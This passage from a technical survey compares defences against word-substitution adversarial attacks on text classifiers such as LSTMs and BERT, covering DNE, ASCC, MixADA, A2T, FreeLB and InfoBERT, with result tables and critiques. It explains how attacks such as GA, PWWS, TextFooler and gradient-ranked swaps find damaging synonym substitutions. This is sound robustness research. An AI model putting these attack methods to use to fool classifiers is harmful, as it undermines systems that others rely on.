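Zhou and colleagues compared DNE with three other defences. Adversarial training adds attacked texts to the training data, and training with interval bounds uses the box around each synonym set. They designed the third, RAN, as a baseline to test whether blending is better than plain substitution. RAN replaces every word with a random member of its synonym set during training and prediction, and combines 16 predictions. It is a reduced form of SAFER, a certified defence that uses 5,000 random variants. It also closely resembles the method in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020), which makes fresh random substitutions in every pass through the training data.

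The attacks were PWWS and two forms of GA. In the filtered form, a language model removes substitutes that don't fit the context, about 65% of the candidates. The unfiltered form is the stronger attack. The table shows accuracy for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on IMDB reviews, with 1,000 random test texts for each attack.

| Defence | Clean | PWWS | GA, filtered | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
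| None | 89.6% | 2.5% | 14.6% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 85.6% | 35.4% | 56.6% | 32.0% |
| Interval bounds | 76.8% | 72.2% | 64.7% | 64.3% |
| RAN | 88.5% | 71.5% | 56.0% | 35.5% |
| DNE | 87.5% | 84.0% | 84.3% | 82.8% |

Training on random substitutions (RAN) does nearly as well as interval bounds against PWWS, a greedy attack, but its accuracy is only half as high against GA, which searches for damaging combinations of substitutions. Random substitutions rarely produce such combinations, so training on them covers few of the worst cases. DNE's accuracy is almost the same under all three attacks.

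The LSTM on IMDB is also the most favourable of the nine cases for DNE. The next table gives accuracy under unfiltered GA for every model in the study. The bag-of-words model adds or averages the word vectors, and the attention model compares the words of the premise with those of the hypothesis.

| Dataset and model | None | Adversarial training | Interval bounds | RAN | DNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
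| IMDB, bag of words | 0.0% | 77.2% | 66.9% | 33.7% | 79.0% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 0.1% | 72.0% | 70.9% | 39.9% | 77.8% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.2% | 32.0% | 64.3% | 35.5% | 82.8% |
| AG News, bag of words | 25.7% | 82.5% | 81.3% | 51.3% | 88.7% |
| AG News, convolutional | 12.5% | 75.3% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 89.1% |
| AG News, LSTM | 11.9% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 51.9% | 89.4% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 8.3% | 59.5% | 71.0% | 27.8% | 71.5% |
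| SNLI, attention | 8.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 30.6% | 74.6% |
| SNLI, BERT | 19.9% | 58.2% | not tested | 27.0% | 62.7% |

DNE has the highest accuracy in every row, but its lead over the next best defence ranges from 18.5 points for the LSTM on IMDB to 0.5 points for the bag-of-words model on SNLI. The smallest leads could be due to chance, because with 1,000 test texts the accuracies being compared each have a standard error of about 1.3 or 1.4 points. Across all nine models and three attacks, another defence beats DNE only once, when RAN reaches 72.7% and DNE 71.5% with BERT on SNLI under PWWS.

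AG News is the easiest dataset to protect, with GA lowering the accuracy of the DNE models by only 0.8 to 2.6 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference from IMDB to length, since a longer text gives the attacker more words to change. But length can't be the whole explanation, because DNE does worse on SNLI hypotheses, which are far shorter than news items. In an eight-word sentence, a single substitution can change a large part of the classifier's evidence.

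SNLI is also the only dataset on which the paper tests DNE with BERT. BERT trained with DNE reaches 90.1% accuracy on unaltered text, only slightly below the 90.5% of an undefended BERT. Zhou and colleagues report no BERT result for training with interval bounds because they considered it an open question whether the method could work on BERT.

### Where the paper's text and tables disagree

The text of the 2021 paper gives the LSTM's accuracy on IMDB under GA as 8.1% for RAN and 82.2% for DNE, but the paper's table lists 35.5% and 82.8%. The 8.1% is left over from the 2020 version, which gave 77.2% for DNE. DNE's lead over RAN was therefore 69.1 points in the 2020 version and 47.3 points in the 2021 table, and the 2021 figure is the one to cite.

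On unaltered IMDB reviews, DNE beats interval bounds on all three models but beats adversarial training only on the LSTM. Adversarial training is more accurate than DNE with the bag-of-words model (86.4% against 84.5%) and the convolutional network (87.0% against 84.4%). The text also states that DNE beats both methods on these reviews, which was true of the 2020 results, where DNE led on all three models.

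Most of DNE's figures changed between the 2020 and 2021 versions, and so did figures for the undefended models. For example, the undefended convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB under PWWS was 18.1% in 2020 and 2.6% in 2021. The figures for adversarial training and interval bounds stayed identical, so they may come from slightly different test conditions than the updated ones. This is another reason not to rely on leads of a point or two.

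### Which parts of the method matter

Zhou and colleagues removed one component at a time and measured the convolutional network's accuracy on IMDB validation reviews, which are kept apart for such comparisons.

| Version | Clean | PWWS | GA, filtered | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNE | 86.2% | 81.4% | 79.4% | 75.4% |
| Direct synonyms only | 86.1% | 67.2% | 55.4% | 30.4% |
| No search for harder blends | 87.8% | 73.6% | 59.6% | 40.8% |
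| Synonyms' vectors not updated together | 86.2% | 77.2% | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| One sample instead of 16 | 85.8% | 79.6% | 72.4% | 66.0% |

Leaving out the synonyms of synonyms lowers accuracy under GA by 45.0 points, the largest loss of any single change. Using one sample instead of an ensemble lowers it by 9.4 points, the smallest loss, so the ensemble contributes least. When both the wider hull and the gradient search are missing, accuracy falls to 48.6% under PWWS and 17.0% under GA. Most of these changes would look fairly harmless if tested only against PWWS, so someone who tunes a defence against a weak attack could easily discard a component that is essential against a stronger one.

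The 45-point loss has two possible explanations. Training on the wider hull may teach the classifier something useful about words in general. Or it may mainly fix a problem caused by DNE's own blending at prediction time, which mixes in words that a narrower hull would leave out of training. A test with plain, unblended word vectors at prediction time would distinguish between these explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include one, since even the version with one sample blends at random.

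A separate experiment suggests that blending itself improves robustness. Zhou and colleagues kept the adversarial training but replaced each blend with a single word picked at random from the wider set. Accuracy under GA was 54.6% with single words and 78.2% with blends drawn evenly from the same set. Clean accuracy was lower with blends, at 82.4% compared with 85%.

### Choosing the Dirichlet settings

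The right α depends on how much clean accuracy the builder will give up. Zhou and colleagues tried six combinations on the same validation reviews. The table's second column shows the average weight of a second-step word as a fraction of a direct synonym's weight.

| α for direct synonyms | Relative weight of second-step words | Clean | PWWS | GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 86.2% | 79.0% | 68.2% |
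| 0.1 | 0.1 | 86.2% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 84.8% | 82.2% | 76.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.02 | 85.6% | 78.8% | 75.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 85.1% | 80.4% | 77.8% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 81.6% | 78.6% | 78.2% |

The last row uses the settings the 2021 paper gives for all its main experiments, an α of 1.0 for direct synonyms and 0.5 for second-step words. It has the highest accuracy under GA but the lowest on clean text and under PWWS. Compared with the second row, its accuracy is 2.8 points higher under GA, 2.8 lower under PWWS and 4.6 lower on clean reviews. The second row looks like the better choice for most uses, and the 2020 version used those settings on IMDB.

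The second row is also identical to the full DNE in the comparison of components. That comparison therefore used the older settings, although according to the 2021 text, all experiments up to that point used the newer ones. Second-step words have far less influence under the older settings. In the example with 5 close and 20 distant words, they would make up 29% of the blend instead of 67%. The paper doesn't show whether each component matters as much under the settings used for the main tables.

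Zhou and colleagues also warn against treating direct synonyms and second-step words equally, because clean accuracy fell to 82.4% when they did so, 3.8 points below the best result. But that run used an α of 1.0 throughout, while the best result used 0.1. Equal treatment also did slightly better than the 81.6% in the last row. The drop therefore seems to come mostly from the larger α for second-step words, not from equal treatment itself.

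The small networks start from 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and train for up to 20 passes through the data, in batches of 32 for reviews and news and 128 for SNLI. BERT trains for three passes in batches of eight. All the models use three search steps and an exponent of three in the confidence weighting.

### When the attacker uses other synonyms

In the main experiments, the defence trains on the same synonym sets that the attacker draws from. Zhou and colleagues removed this advantage in one test by training on GA's lists and attacking with TextFooler, which generates its own candidates. Averaged over convolutional and LSTM models, DNE's accuracy was 30.6% higher than adversarial training's on AG News and 13.4% higher on IMDB.

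The paper reports only these two figures for the test. Neither is an accuracy, so a reader can't tell whether DNE still classified most of the attacked texts correctly or merely failed less often. The lists also weren't very different. TextFooler draws on counter-fitted vectors too, and considers up to 50 neighbours instead of eight, so the attacker's list probably included much of what the defence trained on.

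Li and colleagues report that DNE on BERT kept only 28.7% accuracy under TextFooler on AG News in a later benchmark where defences didn't have the attacker's synonym list. With the list, it kept 44.9%. In *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, Wang and Lin (2025) object to DNE and similar methods mainly because they need such a list in advance. They argue that defenders shouldn't rely on knowing how an attacker finds synonyms, and their own benchmark covers only defences that need no list.

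### Why the results are not a guarantee

The claim that DNE guarantees robustness throughout the hull "with high probability" is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' results. On SNLI, GA reduced the accuracy of BERT with DNE from 90.1% to 62.7%, using substitutes from the synonym sets used in training. For about three in ten of the texts the model had classified correctly, the attack found a point inside the hull where the model failed.

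The method does not guarantee that a trained classifier will resist every word substitution attack. Three gradient steps from a random start lead to a blend that is worse for the classifier than those around it, but there may be worse ones elsewhere in the hull, and the paper calls these points local. Success on the training texts also doesn't ensure success on new ones. The derivation includes a lower bound, but only on the average score over random blends, which can be excellent even when the worst case, which an attacker looks for, is bad.

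Combining 16 predictions doesn't provide a guarantee either. Zhou and colleagues define their smoothed classifier as returning the label the network gives most often over all random blends, and 16 draws give only a rough estimate of how often that is. Even if all 16 agree, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the network gives this label for at least 83% of blends. The program they tested also uses a confidence-weighted average of probabilities instead of counting labels, so a proof about the defined classifier wouldn't automatically apply to it.

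Such an estimate would cover only the text given to the classifier. When the attacker swaps a word, the classifier draws blends from a different hull, and the share of blends it labels correctly may change. A certificate requires a limit on that change for every allowed swap. SAFER computes this limit but DNE does not, so DNE's certified accuracy is unknown.

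## Training on the worst synonyms: convex combinations and real word swaps

DNE starts from random blends of synonyms and moves them a few steps in the direction that increases the classifier's error. Adversarial Sparse Convex Combination (ASCC), the hull-based defence from Dong and colleagues, searches harder for the blend that changes the classifier's prediction most, favouring blends close to a real word. Other defences run an attack on the training texts and train the classifier on the altered texts instead of on blends.

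### How ASCC searches the hull

Like DNE, ASCC blends the vectors in each word's synonym set and uses a softmax to turn unconstrained numbers u into valid weights w. The search therefore never has to project a step back onto the convex hull, which would require finding the hull's corners again whenever training changes the word vectors.

For each training text x with label y, ASCC works with the quantity

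−log p(y | x) + β KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x̂)) − α H(w),

where x̂ is the blended text and H(w) is the entropy of the weights, averaged over the words. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the classifier makes the same prediction for x and x̂ and grows as the predictions move apart. The search changes u to make the whole quantity as large as possible. Training then changes the classifier and the word vectors to make that maximum as small as possible, on average over the training texts. Dong and colleagues set β to 4 and α to 10, and run ten search steps per text.

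The label appears only in the first term, which concerns the original text. ASCC therefore teaches the classifier to label the original correctly and to predict the same thing for the blend. A search that used the label could leave traces of it in the blend, and the classifier might learn to read those traces as a shortcut, as Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) explain in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*

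### What the entropy penalty does

Entropy measures how evenly the weights are spread:

H(w) = −(w₁ log w₁ + ... + wₘ log wₘ).

With three words in the set, weights of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) have an entropy of 0.39, and weights of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) have 1.10. If every word in the text had such weights, the penalty at α = 10 would be 3.9 for the concentrated blend and 11.0 for the even one. With β = 4, the search would choose the even blend only if its divergence exceeded that of the concentrated blend by about 1.76. If the classifier is 95% confident in one of two classes and the concentrated blend leaves that unchanged, the even blend would have to cut the confidence to about 13%.

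The penalty affects only the search, because the entropy doesn't depend on the classifier's parameters. Dong and colleagues varied its weight for a convolutional network on IMDB and a bag-of-words model on SNLI:

| Weight α | IMDB, clean | IMDB, GA | IMDB, PWWS | SNLI, clean | SNLI, GA | SNLI, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.6% | 75.1% | 61.6% | 76.7% | 73.4% | 73.7% |
| 5 | 81.9% | 76.8% | 71.7% | 77.4% | 75.1% | 74.0% |
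| 10 | 82.2% | 78.2% | 75.7% | 77.8% | 76.3% | 75.1% |
| 15 | 81.2% | 76.1% | 78.3% | 76.7% | 73.7% | 73.3% |

On IMDB, a weight of 10 raises accuracy by 14.1 points under PWWS but only 3.1 under GA. In these tests, a language model limited the words GA could use, while PWWS had the full synonym lists. This may be why training close to real words helped more against PWWS. Dong and colleagues call 10 the best weight and argue that a heavier penalty keeps the search from finding damaging blends. Their IMDB results only partly support this, since accuracy under PWWS is highest at 15.

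Zhou and colleagues found that DNE did much better with blends than with single words, which seems to contradict the benefit of staying near real words. But DNE also blends words at prediction time, so its classifier has to handle mixtures, whereas ASCC classifies the unmodified text in a single pass.

### Results on small networks, and word vectors that carry the defence

ASCC's best result is for the LSTM on IMDB, with 79.0% accuracy under GA and 77.1% under PWWS. Without the language-model limit on GA, accuracy is 76.7%. The defence lowers clean accuracy from 88.5% to 82.5%. Zhou and colleagues report higher accuracy for DNE with an LSTM (82.8% under GA without that limit and 87.5% clean), though each group trained its own networks and ran its own attacks.

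ASCC's gain over other defences is smaller on SNLI. With the bag-of-words model, it reaches 76.3% accuracy under GA, compared with 75.0% for training with interval bounds. On clean text, training with interval bounds is more accurate (79.4% against 77.2%). Training the LSTM took about two hours on a GeForce GTX 1080, a consumer graphics card, and the slowest SNLI model took 15 hours.

Much of the robustness is in the word vectors. As in DNE, each training step adjusts all the vectors in a synonym set together. Dong and colleagues took the word vectors from a model trained with ASCC, froze them, and trained a new LSTM on top in the ordinary way. This LSTM kept 73.4% accuracy under GA, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM on frozen GloVe vectors. For a convolutional network, the figures were 72.0% and 8.6%. Clean accuracy was 4.4 points lower for the LSTM and 2.2 lower for the convolutional network.

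A developer could therefore train the vectors once and reuse them in several classifiers. But the attack in this test used the same synonym sets as the training, so the result doesn't show how well the vectors would protect a classifier against other substitutes.

### ASCC on BERT

ASCC raises BERT's accuracy under GA on IMDB from 16.4% to 70.2%, but lowers its clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%. The much smaller LSTM has a higher clean accuracy, 82.5%, with the same defence.

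Dong, Lin and colleagues attribute part of the problem to forgetting. Fine-tuning pulls a model away from what it learned in pretraining, and they argue that training on blends pulls it further because blends are unlike any text the model has seen. They found that the distance between the fine-tuned and pretrained parameters kept growing during training, and grew more when they put more weight on robustness.

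Their remedy, Robust Informative Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model. For each batch of texts with the same label, RIFT trains the classifier so that its internal features for a blended text can be matched to the frozen model's features for the original text, rather than those for the other texts in the batch. The table compares ASCC alone with ASCC plus RIFT for BERT and RoBERTa, a model of the same design with more extensive pretraining.

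| Model and dataset | GA, ASCC alone | GA, with RIFT | PWWS, ASCC alone | PWWS, with RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | 74.8% | 77.2% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 70.3% | 73.5% | 63.3% | 66.3% |
| BERT, SNLI | 75.7% | 77.5% | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 82.6% | 83.5% | 79.9% | 81.1% |

RIFT helps in every case, by 0.9 to 3.2 points. It hardly restores clean accuracy, which rises from 78.1% to 78.3% for BERT on IMDB. This suggests that forgetting, at least as RIFT treats it, explains little of the loss in clean accuracy. Even with RIFT, BERT is less robust on IMDB than the LSTM trained with ASCC.

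### Adding attacked texts to the training data

Early attempts at adversarial data augmentation, which adds correctly labelled attacked texts to the training data, gained little or nothing. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* why some papers had still reported large gains.

Some researchers had attacked only the original model and tested every later model on the same altered texts. Si and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on IMDB again, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the altered texts that TextFooler had made for the first model rose from 3.5% to 76.6%, but when they ran TextFooler afresh against the new model, accuracy was 1.6%. Altered texts are mostly specific to the model they were made for, so a high score on old ones is almost no evidence of robustness.

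Their own method, MixADA (AMDA in the final version), adds mixtures of training examples. It takes two texts at random, original or altered, and averages both their internal representations and their labels:

x̂ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, ŷ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂,

with a random λ between 0 and 1. A positive and a negative review mixed with λ = 0.7 get the label "70% positive, 30% negative". Unlike the blends in DNE and ASCC, these mixtures combine whole texts, which may have different labels, and the mixing happens in the upper layers of BERT. The table gives accuracy on 488 IMDB reviews, with a new attack on every model. The mixtures here average one summary vector per text.

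| Training | BERT, PWWS | BERT, TextFooler | RoBERTa, PWWS | RoBERTa, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.18% | 1.64% | 28.07% | 6.35% |
| Attacked texts added | 25.82% | 3.07% | 24.80% | 12.50% |
| Mixtures of original texts | 31.97% | 2.66% | 41.39% | 22.34% |
| MixADA | 60.86% | 17.42% | 55.12% | 49.18% |

MixADA does far better than either of its components and lowers clean accuracy by at most one point. However, the attacker had no tight limit on how many words it could change. PWWS replaced an average of 45% of the words when attacking RoBERTa with MixADA, so many of the altered texts had probably lost their meaning. MixADA had no advantage over plain augmentation on the stricter benchmark by Li and colleagues, where BERT on AG News kept 38.6% accuracy under TextFooler with plain augmentation and 37.5% with MixADA.

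### Attacks fast enough to run during training

If altered texts become outdated as the model changes, the obvious remedy is to generate new ones throughout training. This is slow because a search such as TextFooler needs hundreds of queries for a long text.

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced a faster attack for adversarial training, called A2T (Attacking to Training). A2T computes the gradient of the loss once and ranks each word by the size of the gradient at its vector, instead of deleting each word in turn. It also uses a smaller sentence model to check similarity. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 seconds with TextFooler.

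A2T first trains the model for one pass over the original texts. Before each of three more passes, it generates new altered texts equal in number to 20% of the training set. Using more altered texts didn't make the model more robust. The table shows attack success rates against BERT before and after this training.

| Attack | IMDB | Short film reviews | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
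| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |

Training with A2T protects well against A2T itself, but outside IMDB it barely helps against the other attacks. A2T strictly limits how much a swap can change the meaning, so the classifier never trains on the looser swaps that TextFooler makes. Yoo and Qi also report that the trained BERT correctly classified 94% of the altered IMDB reviews that TextFooler had used to fool an ordinary BERT. Si and colleagues warn about this kind of test, which reuses texts altered to fool a different model, and new TextFooler attacks on the trained BERT still succeeded 66% of the time.

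A2T barely changes clean accuracy, which rose from 94.0% to 94.5% on IMDB and fell by 0.1 points on SNLI. A variant that takes its candidates from BERT lowered accuracy to 93.1% on IMDB and by 2.4 points on SNLI. Yoo and Qi attribute these drops to candidates that change the meaning of the text, so that its label is wrong in training.

The fast gradient projection method goes further and uses the gradient to choose the replacement too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, estimate how much a swap from vector v to vector v′ would raise the loss as

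(v′ − v) · g,

where g is the gradient of the loss at v. Take a word at (1, 0) with synonyms at (0.6, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.5), and a gradient of (0.5, 1). The estimates are 0.2 for the first synonym and 0.6 for the second, so the second is the better choice. The attack makes the swap with the highest estimate in the whole text, computes a new gradient, and repeats. Attacking 200 AG News items on an LSTM took 29 seconds, compared with 643 for the next fastest attack and about 28,000 for PWWS.

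This speed let Wang and colleagues attack the current model throughout training. Their loss combines the errors on the original and altered texts with a penalty, called logit pairing, on the difference between the two texts' raw class scores. On AG News, under the strongest attack, a genetic one, an undefended LSTM had 26.5% accuracy and the defended LSTM had 88.0%, or 83.0% when trained without logit pairing.

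They also tried TRADES, a method from image recognition that penalises the divergence between the two predictions, but it gave no protection (24.0%). This is surprising because ASCC uses the same kind of divergence term successfully. The term may need a search that maximises the divergence, as the search in ASCC does.

These tests covered only convolutional and recurrent networks. Each used only 200 texts, so the accuracies near 88% have a standard error of about 2.3 points. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) describes the method as limited to models without contextual word vectors, which rules out BERT. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) reports that even training with the fast methods, fast gradient projection and ASCC, takes much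 longer than ordinary training.

### What hulls and real swaps leave uncovered

Real attacks produce the kind of text the classifier will face in use. Any attack that produces text can supply training examples, including attacks that misspell words, and a hull of synonyms can't represent misspellings. But the examples cover only a tiny fraction of the possible variants. With 20,000 IMDB reviews for training, A2T adds at most about 12,000 altered texts over three passes. Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, estimate that a single review has about 2 × 10⁶⁴ allowed variants, even under strict limits.

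The builder also has to choose the attack in advance, and training against one attack can make the classifier more vulnerable to another. When Ivgi and Berant retrained BERT on texts altered by TextFooler, its accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler rose from 70.2% to 77.5%, but its accuracy under an attack that tries random combinations of synonyms fell from 73.1% to 67.7%.

A search inside a hull can in principle reach any combination of allowed swaps, regardless of the order in which an attacker would try them, but it visits only a few points per text. Training on points that match no word may partly explain why ASCC loses so much clean accuracy while A2T loses almost none. A2T also trains on stricter swaps, which may also contribute to the difference.

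Like DNE, ASCC does worse when the attacker uses a different synonym list. In Li and colleagues' tests on AG News, BERT with ASCC kept 39.0% accuracy under TextFooler when trained on the attacker's list and 28.2% when not. Defences still commonly assume a known list. *S-GBT* (2026), for example, lets the attacker replace a word only with one of its nearest neighbours within a set distance. Blending is also awkward in BERT, which splits rarer words into pieces, so a word and its synonym may occupy different numbers of positions.

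### Random variants or the worst one

Searching for the worst variant of each text takes a lot of computation, so a developer could train on random variants instead. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) discusses a similar choice outside text, between training on the most damaging variations of an input and training on a diverse set of them. Dong and colleagues consider random variants ineffective. Under GA, ASCC beat random augmentation by 46.0 points on IMDB but by only 7.8 on SNLI. They count an average of 6¹⁰⁸ combinations per text on IMDB, compared with about 1,800 on SNLI.

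Ivgi and Berant compared random and searched variants, using real swaps from one fixed set of allowed substitutions. They used TextFooler and their own best-first search, which can return to an earlier altered text when the current one stops looking promising. They tested BERT on IMDB and a large RoBERTa on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. They counted a text as robust only if both TextFooler and best-first search failed to change the answer with 2,000 queries each.

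| Altered texts used in training | IMDB | BoolQ | Training time on IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 50.0% | 1× |
| Eight random variants per text, made once | 60.9% | 61.3% | 8× |
| TextFooler, run once | 49.0% | 61.5% | 56× |
| Best-first search, run once | 54.3% | 62.3% | 60× |
| Worst of 1,000 random variants, at every step | 68.5% | 66.0% | 249× |
| TextFooler, at every step | 67.4% | 65.3% | 58× |
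| Best-first search, at every step | 78.9% | 68.7% | 271× |

On IMDB, training on random variants works better than training on a one-off attack and takes a fraction of the time; on BoolQ, it works nearly as well. The one-off attack finds the weak points of a model that the builder then discards. Searching helps when it is repeated as the model trains. Best-first search at every step adds 18 points on IMDB over eight random variants, but takes about 34 times as long to train. It also raised accuracy under GA, which was not used in training, from 54.1% to 81.9%. None of these methods reduced clean accuracy on IMDB.

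The 78.9% comes from an easier test than ASCC's 79.0%. Ivgi and Berant let the attacker change only 10% of the words and removed swaps that altered the part of speech or made the text much less probable. These limits also make the altered texts more likely to be valid. People correctly labelled 96% of the IMDB reviews altered by best-first search and 98% of the originals.

Si and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about renewing the altered texts. When they regenerated the texts in every pass instead of once, the accuracy of RoBERTa with MixADA under the PWWS attack fell from 41.9% to 28.8%. They suggest that attacking a half-trained model in the early passes produces weak examples. A2T avoids this by training on the original texts first. Si and colleagues ran this test only on SST-2, whose sentences are so short that they have an average of 28 allowed variants each, by Ivgi and Berant's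 count. Ivgi and Berant gained less than a point on that dataset from renewing the attack at every step.

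## Adversarial fine-tuning with changes to word vectors

Adversarial fine-tuning adds a small change to the word vectors of each training text, chosen to raise the classifier's loss as much as possible, and trains the classifier to give the right answer anyway. Unlike DNE and ASCC, it needs no list of synonyms, and the changed vectors usually don't match any word. Researchers first used the method to make classifiers more accurate on ordinary text, not to resist attacks.

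### The worst change within a limit

Let X stand for the word vectors of a text, y for its label and δ for the change to the vectors. With L for the loss and θ for the classifier's parameters, training aims for

min over θ of the average, over training texts, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(X + δ, y; θ) ].

The inner maximum is the most damage that a change no longer than the norm bound ε can do, and the outer minimum adjusts the classifier to make that damage as small as possible. The length ‖δ‖ is usually the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates of every word's change, so the bound applies to the whole text, not to each word. A change of length 0.6 moves each vector by 0.13 when spread evenly over 20 words, but by only 0.04 when spread evenly over 200.

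Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, applied this idea to word vectors. They estimated the worst change with a single step,

δ = −ε g / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient of log p(y | X),

which lowers the probability of the right label as fast as possible. A network could make such changes harmless by learning enormous word vectors, so Miyato and colleagues rescaled the vectors to a fixed mean and variance.

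A variant called virtual adversarial training cut their LSTM's error rate on IMDB from 7.39% to 5.91%. It penalises the divergence between the predictions before and after the change, much as ASCC does, so it needs no labels and could also learn from 50,000 unlabelled reviews. Random changes to the vectors helped less than adversarial ones. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient and so hardly affects the loss.

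Miyato and colleagues did not present their method as a defence. They pointed out that a changed vector does not match any word and that an attacker presumably cannot alter the vectors directly.

### Projected gradient descent

A single step finds the worst change only if the loss rises in a straight line. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a method from image recognition, takes several smaller steps and checks the direction each time:

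1. Start with δ at zero or at a small random value.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to δ.
3. Move δ by a fixed distance α, the step size, in the direction of g.
4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until K steps are complete, then train the classifier on X + δ.

One round of steps 2 to 4 amounts to

δ ← Π(δ + α g / ‖g‖),

where Π stands for the shrinking, or projection.

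For example, a word vector might have two coordinates, with a step size of 0.3 and a bound of 0.5. If the first gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5 and δ moves from (0, 0) to (0.18, 0.24). If the next gradient is (4, 3), δ moves to (0.42, 0.42). Its length is now 0.59, which exceeds the bound, so the projection shrinks δ to (0.35, 0.35).

Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so finding the change with K-step PGD adds K of these pairs to the one that ordinary training needs for each update.

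### How FreeLB reuses the search

A backward pass that computes the gradient for the word vectors can also give the gradient for the classifier's parameters at almost no extra cost. PGD uses only the last of these parameter gradients. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, average them over all K points of the search,

(1/K) × [∇L(X + δ₀) + ∇L(X + δ₁) + ... + ∇L(X + δ_(K−1))],

and then update the parameters once. As in DNE, the classifier learns from mild changes as well as severe ones. The result resembles training on a batch K times as large, and the name is short for "free large-batch". An earlier method, FreeAT, updated the parameters after every step, so each change targeted a version of the model that the update had just replaced.

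Fine-tuning often uses dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. If the selection changed at each step of the search for an adversarial change to the word vectors, each step would attack a slightly different network, so FreeLB keeps the same selection throughout a search. On RTE, a small textual entailment dataset, this raised the accuracy of a large RoBERTa model from 87.1% to 88.1%.

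Zhu and colleagues studied how adversarial training affects accuracy, rather than its security benefits. In image recognition, adversarial training can lower accuracy on unaltered images by 10 to 15 points, but several researchers had observed the opposite in language models. Zhu and colleagues' method, FreeLB, raised BERT's average score on GLUE, a collection of nine language understanding tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. They tested robustness by measuring how much the loss could rise when the word vectors changed slightly, but the test included no word substitution attack.

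### What TA-VAT and InfoBERT change

FreeLB starts each search at a random point, even if it has seen the same words many times. Token-aware virtual adversarial training (TA-VAT), which Li and Qiu (2020) introduced in *TAVAT*, stores the last change it found for each word and starts from there when the word appears again. It also gives influential words more room. At each step it multiplies the change to word i by

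‖ηᵢ‖ / (the largest ‖ηⱼ‖ in the text),

where ηᵢ is the current change to that word's vector. If the changes to "wonderful" and "scene" have lengths of 0.2 and 0.05, the factors are 1 and 0.25. The bound on the whole text still applies afterwards.

TA-VAT is also meant mainly to improve clean accuracy, and it helps most when training data is scarce. On RTE, BERT's accuracy was 63.5% with ordinary fine-tuning, 70.0% with FreeLB and 74.0% with TA-VAT. Accuracy under attack rose much less. Li and Qiu report 15.8% on IMDB under TextFooler, compared with 13.6% for an ordinary BERT, although the attack had to change 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%. The baseline's accuracies match those in the *BERT-ATTACK* paper, so the two models may not have been attacked under the same conditions.

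InfoBERT is the exception, because its authors aimed at robustness from the start. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, add two terms to the training objective, both based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Training maximises

I(Y; T) − nβ × (sum of I(Xᵢ; Tᵢ) over all n words) + α × (sum of I(Tₖ; Z) over selected words),

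where Y is the label, Xᵢ a word, Tᵢ its vector, T all the vectors together and Z the network's summary of the whole text. Here α and β are weights. The first term corresponds to ordinary training. The second discourages word vectors from carrying more detail than the task needs. The third ties the summary to words that are informative but hard to exploit. To select them, InfoBERT computes one gradient and ranks the words by its size at each vector. It might keep those between the 50th and 80th percentiles, leaving out both punctuation and the words that are easiest to attack.

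On SNLI examples that TextFooler had altered to fool a large BERT, an ordinary BERT scored 0%, InfoBERT 36.7%, FreeLB 46.6% and the two combined 50.8%. These gains are weak evidence because the test used the same fixed set of altered texts for every model, a method that Si and colleagues showed to be misleading. RoBERTa without any defence scored 56.6% on the same set, more than any of these BERT models. The gains were much smaller on Adversarial NLI, a test set that people wrote to fool language models. BERT scored 26.5% there with ordinary training, 27.4% with FreeLB and 28.7% with InfoBERT.

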